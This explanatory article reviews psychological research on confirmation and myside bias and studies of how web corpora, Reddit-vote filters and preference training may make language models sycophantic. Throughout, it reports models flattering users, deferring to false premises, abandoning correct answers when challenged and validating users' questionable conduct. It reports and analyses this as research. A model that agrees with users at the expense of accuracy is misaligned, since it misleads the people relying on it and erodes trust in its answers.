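# Confirmation bias in web training data, and whether language models reinforce what users already believe

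## What confirmation bias and sycophancy are, and how a language model is trained

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Francis Bacon described it in 1620, and psychologists have run experiments on it since about 1960. Computer scientists now study it too because of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn to write from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the people who wrote that text often argued for their own side. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Researchers disagree about whether human confirmation bias causes sycophancy, and about whether people who consult chatbots become more convinced of what they already thought.

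Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, uses the term for "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". It describes people who build a one-sided case while believing that they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a barrister, who knowingly presents one side. Some of these people want to keep a belief. Others test a belief in a one-sided way even though they have no stake in the answer, which is harder to explain.

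### Looking for evidence, weighing it and choosing sources

In the best-known demonstration of lopsided testing, Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether the set fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed something narrower, such as "increasing by two", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that they fitted, and announced the wrong rule. These tests could not expose the mistake, because any set that increases by two also fits the real rule; the student needed to try a set like 2, 4, 7, which fits the real rule but not the guess.

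Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong (one student never announced a rule). The six also tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for the others. Three students who were told their rule was wrong later announced the same rule in different words.

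Wason designed the task so that confirming trials would mislead, which limits what we can infer from it about everyday reasoning. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave the students' habit a more neutral name, the positive test strategy, which means checking a guess by looking at cases where it predicts a yes. Whether this strategy fails depends on how the guess relates to the truth. In Wason's task, every sequence that fits the guess also fits the true rule, so positive tests always get a yes. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", testing the guess "increasing by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have gotten a no and disproved it.

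Klayman and Ha also worked out when positive tests are the better bet. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case the guess picks out turns out to lack the property in question, and z⁻ the chance that a case the guess leaves out turns out to have it. Either discovery shows that the guess is wrong. If the guess picks out about as many cases as really have the property, a share p of all cases, then approximately

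z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

and z⁺ is the larger of the two whenever p is below one half. Suppose that one person in a hundred has some disease, and that a doctor's list of risk factors also picks out one person in a hundred but is right about only half of them. Examining someone on the list exposes an error half the time. Examining someone off the list exposes one about once in two hundred tries. Klayman and Ha argue that most of what people try to explain or predict is rare in this sense, so that looking where one expects a yes is often sensible.

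Someone who types "caffeine risks" into a search box is running a positive test. The query is narrow, meaning that its wording presumes one side, though the person typing it may not want to be proved right. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, distinguish this bias in the question from bias in how people attend to the answer. A search engine can correct for a narrow query by returning broader results, but that helps only if the person takes them seriously.

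In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper published the classic experiment on how people treat evidence once they have it. Guess and Coppock (2020) reran it and described the original procedure in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, together with criticisms of their methods. On scales from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Reading the same mixed evidence apparently moved the two groups further apart, with supporters reporting a shift of 1.5 points towards capital punishment and opponents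 a shift of 1.7 points away from it.

Later work has reproduced the lopsided ratings. Guess and Coppock put 118 people through the same procedure online in 2014 and found rating gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Their participants also reported moving further apart, but Guess and Coppock think this shows much less than Lord and colleagues believed, because the original experiment had no control condition and asked people how far their views had moved instead of measuring those views before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views directly has found polarisation. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both shifted in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarisation after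 mixed evidence is real but infrequent. People rate evidence they dislike as weaker, but mostly still change their views in response to it. To show that a conversation with a chatbot hardened somebody's views, a study would need a comparison group and a direct measure of those views, both of which the 1979 study lacked.

Selective exposure, which means choosing sources or information that agree with one's existing views, happens before a person weighs any evidence. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion and then pick what to read from a list of article titles, half supporting the opinion and half opposing it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled results from 300 groups of participants. The average preference for agreeable material was d = 0.36, a little over a third of a standard deviation. They translate this into an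 odds ratio of 1.92, meaning that people were almost twice as likely to select material that agreed with them.

The preference varied widely around that average. It was 0.51 on issues tied to people's values and 0.24 on other issues. It disappeared when the material that agreed with participants was of low quality, and it reversed to −0.39 in 11 groups where the opposing material was more useful for the task, such as preparing for a debate. The participants were also unrepresentative, since 84 per cent of the groups consisted of university students, and 86 per cent of the groups took part in a laboratory. The few groups that were not made up only of students showed a stronger preference, 0.66. The median publication year was 1981, so most of this work predates the web. The "almost twice" figure therefore applies better to students choosing articles from a short list than to people browsing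 today.

Language models learn from what people write, so myside bias, the habit of producing mainly arguments for one's own side, matters more for them than any of these. Nickerson reviews experiments in which people asked to discuss a controversial issue gave reasons for the side they favoured and neglected the other, although participants in one study could supply opposing reasons when the experimenter asked for them. Readers may encourage the habit. Nickerson cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which many people gave one-sided arguments higher marks than two-sided ones. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues from 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants that partiality is not confined to one political camp. If this holds for writing too, a large collection of web pages could consist mostly of one-sided documents and yet have no overall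 lean.

### How a language model is trained

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Developers train a model in stages, using different text in each.

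Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer assembles a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, mainly web pages, with books, computer code, scientific papers and a growing share of text that other models wrote. Filters remove spam and duplicates. The model then predicts each token in the corpus from the tokens before it, and the training program nudges the weights to make the true next token more probable. In mathematical terms, it minimises the average of

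−log p(next token | preceding text).

That formula has no term for truth, balance or a user. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given. Given the first half of a blog post about the dangers of caffeine, it will probably write a second half that also describes the dangers, because posts that begin that way usually continue that way.

A base model makes a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page of exam exercises would. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example prompts paired with good answers, written by paid writers or existing models. The model learns to predict the answers token by token. These examples are a tiny fraction of the size of the pretraining corpus, but they shape how the model responds. They can also shape how it treats a user who is mistaken,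 since somebody had to decide what a good answer to such a user looks like.

Preference training uses comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a paid rater, an ordinary user clicking on a thumb, or another model working from written guidelines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores have to fit the choices according to the rule

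P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning. The developer then adjusts the chat model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model; it directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

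Pretraining makes the model's text resemble what people wrote, and preference training then shifts it toward what judges liked. If the judges slightly favor agreement, their scores would reflect that preference along with their preferences for clarity and correctness, and the reward model cannot distinguish among them. Developers now also do a good deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and a judge's opinions have less influence.

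### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, and neither is adapting a recipe for a vegetarian. To test for sycophancy, researchers commonly ask a model the same question several times, varying only what the user claims to believe, and check whether the substance of the answer changes.

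Sycophancy covers several kinds of behaviour. A model may agree with a stated opinion, for instance by calling an essay on rent control persuasive when the user says they like it and weak when the user says they dislike it. It may defer to a false claim in the prompt. If asked why Einstein failed mathematics at school, it may explain why, although he did not fail. It may also capitulate, which means dropping an answer because the user objects. For example, a model that has correctly multiplied 17 by 24 to get 408 may apologise and offer another number when the user says only "I don't think so". Finally, a model may validate the user's conduct, for example by telling someone who has hidden a large debt from a partner that they were only protecting their own peace of mind.

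These forms of sycophancy need not occur together, and a test for one is weak evidence about another. When a model gives in to a user over a multiplication, no conviction the user cares about is involved. When a model approves of a user's conduct, it often makes no factual claim that could be marked wrong, which makes this form hard to measure. Sycophancy also differs from confirmation bias as psychologists use the term, which concerns how a reasoner treats evidence about its own hypothesis. Models can show confirmation bias too. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's task, with no user to agree with, and found that they often tested sets of numbers that fitted their own guesses.

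### Slant and viewpoint reinforcement

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether their country should build more nuclear power stations, one saying they are in favour and the other that they are against, and we score each answer from −1 (wholly against) to +1 (wholly in favour). A model whose answers to both people score +0.6 has a slant, meaning that it leans the same way whoever is asking. A model whose answers score +0.6 for the supporter and −0.6 for the opponent has no slant on average, but it shows viewpoint reinforcement, because its answers lean towards each user's view. A model can show both. If its answers score +0.8 for the supporter and +0.2 for the opponent, its slant is the average, +0.5, and its reinforcement is the 0.3 by which each answer differs from that average.

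Only a comparison between users with different views can distinguish slant from reinforcement. Suppose 70 users in 100 favour nuclear power and the model favours it in every answer. Those 70 hear agreement, although the model took no account of their views, and the other 30 hear disagreement. Someone who looked only at the 70 could easily mistake slant for reinforcement. A finding that a corpus or a model leans to the left or the right does not compare users, so it cannot show whether the model reinforces what they believe.

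The two also work differently inside the system. A chatbot normally runs on the same weights for everyone, so a slant can come from the weights alone. An answer can follow a particular user only if something about that user reaches the model as text, through the wording of the question, earlier messages or notes the service has stored, and if training has taught the model to respond to it.

In a second sense of viewpoint reinforcement, an answer reinforces a view if it leaves the user more convinced of it. A user may read an answer that agrees with them without becoming more convinced. They may also become more convinced after reading a balanced answer, because they discount the half they dislike.

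There are four views on whether language models reinforce users' beliefs and, if so, why. The first attributes reinforcement to the pretraining corpus, since people write one-sidedly and models learn to continue a text in the direction it started. The second attributes it to training on human approval. On this view, raters prefer answers that agree with them, and preference training teaches models to give such answers. The third, which comes from research on search engines, attributes it to users, whose narrow queries return one-sided answers even from a system with no tendency to please them. The fourth holds that the main effect is not reinforcement, and that models pull users of every persuasion towards mainstream opinion.

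## The view that models learn one-sidedness from what people write

On this view, reinforcement comes from the pretraining corpus. People who write about a disputed question mostly argue for their own side. Readers who already agree share what they write and vote for it, and organisations that build corpora have treated those votes as a sign of quality. A model predicts the next word better when it infers who is writing and continues as that person would, so a prompt that reveals the user's opinions should produce text that shares them. There is good evidence that people write one-sidedly and that models keep track of authors, but the evidence about votes is weaker.

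### Why people argue for their own side

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that people argue one-sidedly because reasoning evolved for persuasion. Speakers need reasons that will convince others, and listeners need to tell good reasons from bad ones. Someone making a case therefore looks for support and ignores contrary evidence, except where they expect to have to rebut it. Listeners who only want to be well informed should judge more evenly. The theory also predicts that people favour their own claims, not confirmation in general, and so should be good at finding flaws in other people's claims. This fits the results of later versions of Wason's number task. Fewer than one in ten participants managed to refute their own guess, even when told to try, but participants seem to have tried harder, and given up the guess more readily, when it came from someone else.

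Mercier and Sperber regard one-sided reasoning as an efficient division of labour among people who disagree and want the truth, since each side checks the other's arguments. It works badly among people who agree, because everyone contributes reasons, nobody examines them, and the group becomes more confident. Much opinion writing on the web resembles one side of a discussion between people who disagree. A columnist makes a case and the reply, if there is one, appears on another site, so the two are separate documents in the corpus.

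Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary story depends on a claim they never adequately defended, about the evolutionary advantage of influencing other people. However, the reason people write this way doesn't affect what models learn from their writing.

Several experiments show that people favor their own side when they argue. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked 112 undergraduates for arguments for and against their own position on three issues. The students produced more arguments for their own side, though the gap was smaller among those with more years of education. Intelligence seems to make little difference. Mercier and Sperber cite work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West in which the bias affected people more or less regardless of general ability,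 so a corpus written by more intelligent people would not necessarily be more balanced.

Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, studied essays, which are closer to what a corpus contains. They told 86 students about a proposal for two years of compulsory mathematics, which all but two of them disliked, and assigned each student to argue for it or against it. The students could read 16 short arguments, eight on each side, and most read nearly all of them. Wolfe and Britt counted an essay as biased only if it entirely omitted the other side, and 40 per cent of the essays did. The rate was 43 per cent among students defending the proposal and 36 per cent among those opposing it, a difference that chance could explain. Telling students to read for a balanced understanding cut the rate from 50 to 28 per cent.

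Since students defending a proposal they disliked were just as one-sided, Wolfe and Britt conclude that the bias comes more from people's idea of what an argument should look like than from their convictions. This is compatible with the corpus view, because a model learns only from the essay. Their earlier analysis of 35 published essays supports that view less well, because every *USA Today* editorial in the sample mentioned the other side, as did 70 per cent of the shorter pieces that the newspaper printed in opposition. The writers usually mentioned the other side to rebut it.

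Experienced writers are one-sided in a weaker sense than students, because they mention opposing points but arrive at one conclusion. A program that predicts the next word may still learn one-sidedness from their writing. After a sentence reporting that critics find nuclear power too slow to build, a column in favour of nuclear power will probably continue with "but", and a model trained on many such columns will learn to predict it.

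### What readers vote for

Corpus builders have relied heavily on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, where users vote posts and comments up or down. A post's score, often called karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

If readers upvote what they agree with, the highest-scoring text in a community will lean further towards that community's opinion than the text as a whole. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users and found a modest effect of this kind. Views that fitted the community were 1.33 times as likely to receive an upvote as views that did not, with a margin of 0.37 either way, a range that just includes no difference. The gap between the two kinds of view was wider for posting than for upvoting. Upvoting is anonymous, and for about half of the views that went against the community, participants were likely to upvote even when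 they were unwilling to post. Dissenters' silence may therefore skew a community's text more than voting does.

Other evidence, from Reddit, is harder to weigh. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) cites interviews with the moderators of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit that aims at accurate history. They reported that visitors mostly upvote comments that suit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes. The paper also cites a study of a subreddit for the QAnon conspiracy theory, in which members who eventually left had started to receive lower scores for their dissenting comments. Both examples come from communities where people hold strong opinions, and the first rests on moderators' impressions. In addition, *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (2021) found no echo chamber in the comments that supporters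 of the 2016 presidential candidates exchanged.

Even if votes closely reflected opinion, that opinion would differ between subreddits, and the lean of the pooled posts would depend on which communities were larger or more active.

### Votes as a measure of quality

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select training data for GPT-2, the model introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers wanted a large and varied collection of web pages, but much of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. They instead took pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping a link only if it had received at least 3 karma, which they called a rough indicator that others had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave them 45 million links. After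 they removed duplicates, cleaned the text and took out Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents remained, which they named WebText.

Three karma is a low threshold, and users voted on the link, not on the page's author. A community that upvotes an opponent's article to laugh at it also adds that article to the corpus. Votes therefore helped determine which pages GPT-2 was trained on, but a page's inclusion does not show that readers agreed with it.

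Reddit votes later affected the selection of pages that nobody had posted there. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open corpus of 800 gigabytes, whose builders took OpenWebText2, a public collection built on the same principle as WebText, as their standard for good writing. They trained a small classifier to tell OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl pages, then used its scores to keep about 24 per cent of the pages, favouring those that resembled OpenWebText2. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, whose builders used votes more directly. They dropped Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes, arguing that low-scoring comments are more often buried deep in a thread or part of a heated exchange. If so, the rule removes some quarrels from the corpus, and a model trained on the remaining text is trained on fewer examples of people contradicting each other.

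The filter that open projects have copied most visibly comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually shortened to DCLM. It is a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers that language models wrote. The rest came from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The builders joined each question to its highest-scoring answer and kept the pair if the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments. They then used the classifier to score every page in the pool and kept the highest-scoring pages.

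Approval clearly played a part in this, but it was probably not approval of opinions. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers, and that they cover a wide range of subjects. The classifier is also very simple and classifies a page by its words and short phrases. It can learn what a patient explanation sounds like, but it has little means of learning whether the explainer agreed with the asker. Many questions on r/explainlikeimfive, such as why the sky is blue, have no sides to take.

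Current open corpora mix votes with other signals. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose training data is public. The model's developers followed DCLM's recipe, keeping the r/explainlikeimfive answers and OpenHermes 2.5, and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. As a result, a web page now scores well partly for resembling a chatbot's answer. The developers also sorted web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, so that they could set the proportions of the 480 resulting groups separately.

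Other builders use a language model's judgments instead of people's votes. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) recounts that the builders of FineWeb-Edu, another widely used web corpus, had Llama 3 judge how educational pages were. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's filter alongside one of its own. Its own filter's examples of good text are 190,000 documents that a model wrote and 10,000 web pages that a model rated highly for educational value. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training on general web text was 1.35 times as efficient with the Beam team's own classifier as with DCLM's. This suggests that DCLM's filter is no longer the best available.

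None of these filters checks whether a page agrees with anybody. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), "quality" means only how useful a classifier expects a page to be for pretraining, which stands in for benchmark scores. If Reddit's voters lean one way, their votes may have given some corpora a slant. But the filters do not explain how a model would learn to follow each user's opinion, so anyone who holds the corpus view has to explain that by the way models predict text.

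### Continuing in character

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained only to predict text will sometimes form a rough internal representation of the writer's beliefs and aims, and that this representation then affects what the model writes next. The web as a whole contradicts itself, but an individual page is mostly consistent because one person wrote it for one purpose. A model that infers what sort of person is writing can therefore predict the rest of the page better.

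Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by a single author, with no label for the kind of author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. In 31 per cent of the new articles, every statement fitted the first kind of author. In 33 per cent, every statement fitted the second, and the remaining articles fitted only an author who believed both sets. Halfway through an article, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote articles of that kind 89 per cent of the time.

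Larger models trained on real text do something similar, though less cleanly. Andreas reviews a 2017 experiment in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing any star ratings. One of its units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and matched the ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Forcing that unit up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Another experiment used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the difference must have come from the sort of author they suggested.

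A small calculation shows why training produces this behaviour and how far it goes. Picture a corpus in which two camps of equal size write about some proposal. Members of the first camp write "pro" 90 per cent of the time and members of the second 10 per cent of the time. A well-trained model's prediction averages over the possible authors:

P(pro | prompt) = P(first camp | prompt) × 0.9 + P(second camp | prompt) × 0.1

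If the prompt gives nothing away, each camp has a probability of one half and the answer is 50 per cent. Now let the prompt contain a turn of phrase that is nine times as common in the first camp. The odds become 9 to 1, and the model should predict "pro" with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Pretraining penalises a model that doesn't use the phrase in its predictions. On texts of this kind, a model that always predicts 50 per cent has an average loss, −log p, of 0.69, while one that predicts 82 per cent has an average loss of 0.47. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds that the writer belongs to the first camp to 81 to 1, and the prediction to 89 per cent. The prediction can never go above 90 per cent, because members of the first camp sometimes write the opposite.

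All this assumes that the same person is still writing. A chatbot's user writes a message and somebody else answers it. So let the next text be another person's reply to a known member of the first camp, and let h be the share of repliers who belong to that camp too. Then

P(pro) = h × 0.9 + (1 − h) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.8h.

If 60 per cent of the people who reply belong to the person's camp, the model should predict "pro" 58 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent do, it should predict "pro" 42 per cent of the time, and so disagree with the person more often than not. Both camps write the same one-sided text in either case, and the model recognises them equally well, so whether it agrees depends on which camp it expects the next writer to come from.

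A model may also detect what a user hopes to hear without saying it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, could read from the internal states of six models whether a writer wanted something acknowledged or evaluated. This worked in base models too, so pretraining seems to be enough to produce the representation. Yet three of the six models did not act on that intent in their default answers.

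### The biography test

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested this directly in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their prompts, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. For example, a user might say they are a retired officer who votes for conservative candidates, then ask whether the government should be larger or smaller. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so a model whose answers don't depend on the user's description should score about 50 per cent.

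Language models wrote the biographies, which made it easy to produce many combinations. The three sets in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) pair 32 questions from surveys of researchers in natural language processing with 32 identities each, 109 philosophy topics with 9, and 17 topics from a quiz on political types with 58. Pairing one question with many identities distinguishes a model that agrees with each user from one that favours the same answer for everyone.

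Perez and colleagues found that larger models agreed with users more often. Their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90 per cent of the time on questions about philosophy and language processing. Models with only pretraining agreed about as much as models that had also had preference training. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, since the web contains many conversations between people with similar views, for instance on Reddit. Later tests of other base models have ranged from no lean towards the user's view to about 72 per cent agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured the higher figure on the same question sets in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

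This was once the best evidence for the corpus view. The agreement was there before any rater had judged an answer, and the effect of size makes sense if larger models are better at picking up clues about an author. But the test doesn't show how a base model interprets the prompt. A biography followed by a question with two lettered options looks much like a questionnaire that one person has filled in. A model that treats it as one will give the option that person would choose, which is the correct prediction and involves no deference.

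The camp example is a reason to take that possibility seriously. With its invented figures, a model continuing the user's own text can reach almost 90 per cent agreement. A model predicting someone else's reply reaches 74 per cent if four in five repliers share the user's camp, and 90 only if all of them do. Real opinions may divide people more sharply than 90 to 10, so the comparison proves nothing about the models that Perez and colleagues tested. Still, very high scores are easier to explain if the model is continuing the user's own text than if it learned to agree from conversations. One could test this by keeping the biography and changing the label on the next speaker. If the model is predicting authors, its agreement should fall sharply when the label says that the reply comes from a known opponent.

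### Whose side the model takes

The corpus view is weakest where it moves from one-sided writing to agreement with the reader. Someone who opposes nuclear power writes against it whether or not the reader agrees, and a model that learns to imitate such people learns to do the same. Andreas's encyclopedia is an extreme case because its authors write what they believe with no reader in mind. The network he trained on it could act as any of the three kinds of author but was not itself one of them. Andreas adds that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition.

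Mercier and Sperber's theory holds that people are biased towards their own claims and skilled at attacking opposing ones, so a supporter and an opponent in conversation would contradict each other. A model that learned only from such exchanges would argue with its users rather than reinforce their beliefs. To learn agreement, it needs many texts in which writers adapt what they say to what the addressee already thinks, such as consolation in a support forum, thanks to a like-minded blogger, or a salesperson's answer to a customer.

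Defenders of the corpus view can reply that such texts are common because people join forums where others think as they do, and those who disagree often stay silent, as the Reddit survey found. If so, h is well above one half for much of the web, and a model could learn agreement from ordinary conversation even if the corpus contained no flattery. However, this is a claim about who replies to whom, so evidence that individual documents are one-sided cannot establish it.

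Even a high h would not be enough to predict how a chatbot behaves. The reply to a user's message comes from an assistant, a character that appears in little of the web text written before chatbots existed. A base model has to extrapolate the assistant's behavior from similar sources, such as encyclopedias, help desks or conversations between friends, and each of these would lead to a different reply to a mistaken user.

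## The view that training on human approval teaches models to agree

On this view, sycophancy comes mainly from preference training. Human judges prefer agreement only slightly, but when a reward model learns this preference, training a language model to maximize that reward produces a strong tendency to agree.

This view explains why models agree with whichever side the user takes, which is harder to explain with the corpus view. A judge compares two replies to a particular person. If supporters and opponents of nuclear power both give better marks to answers that take their side, the reward model learns to score agreement highly without learning anything about nuclear power. This could happen even if the pretraining corpus were perfectly balanced. The view also accounts for forms of sycophancy that have little to do with one-sided writing, such as praising a poem because the user wrote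 it.

### What Anthropic's raters rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first detailed evidence. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32 per cent of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86 per cent. All five assistants are now long out of date, but the paper's analysis of the ratings used to train such models remains more relevant.

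The ratings came from a public Anthropic dataset called hh-rlhf, in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of these pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in data not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

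No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful replies, but GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so the regression would miss errors that GPT-4 failed to detect.

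Sharma and colleagues then tested whether Claude 2's reward model would score agreement above accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and used Claude 2's plausibility ratings to sort them into eight levels of difficulty. Each misconception had three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but at the hardest level it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

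The 95 per cent figure shows how often the reward model preferred carefully selected flattery to a bare correction. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training rewards flattery. The agreeing replies were unusually polished, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so they may have lost because they were unhelpful.

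People did somewhat better. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up.

Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistake or agree with a wrong answer the user had suggested. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began,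 so approval cannot be its only source.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25 per cent. The reward model often chose sycophantic replies when a better judge would have chosen truthful ones, though it didn't make the replies more sycophantic in this test.

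### How a slight preference becomes a habit

These mixed results raise the question of when preference training increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions mathematically. They start from the standard goal of RLHF, which is to make

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

as large as possible. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this number.) The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, the rescaling cancels out and leaves

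new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β).

DPO aims at the same solution.

Suppose that agreeing answers score 0.2 higher than disagreeing ones. Under the rule that links scores to judges' choices, judges then pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. A model that began by agreeing half the time goes from even odds to 7.4 to 1, so it now agrees 88 per cent of the time. If it began at 70 per cent, it ends at about 95. The model does not reproduce the judges' 55 to 45 split, because training favours whichever kind of answer scores higher.

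These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends heavily on β. At a β of 0.5, the same model would go from 50 per cent to only 60. The gap is realistic, though, since the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a feature was six percentage points, which corresponds to a gap of 0.24.

The effect also depends on how often the base model endorsed the false claim. If it did so once in a thousand answers, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the rate to about seven in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is little amplification where the base model already has high confidence in the answer. The danger is greatest where its confidence is low or the question has no settled answer.

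Because real answers do not all get the same score, more intense training can reduce sycophancy. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 19 in 20 corrections score 0 and the other scores 5, agreeing answers score better on average, so gentle training favours them slightly. With β at 10, a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 52 per cent of the time. More intense training, with β at 1, strongly favours the high-scoring corrections, and agreement falls to about 25 per cent.

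Shapira and colleagues also asked which rater preferences would make agreement score higher. The score depends on the average of the log odds, which gives great weight to lopsided results, so raters can choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and agreement can still score lower. If agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, it wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet its average score is slightly lower than that of corrections. Raters who tolerate mild flattery but firmly reject blatant falsehoods could thus produce a reward model that discourages agreement.

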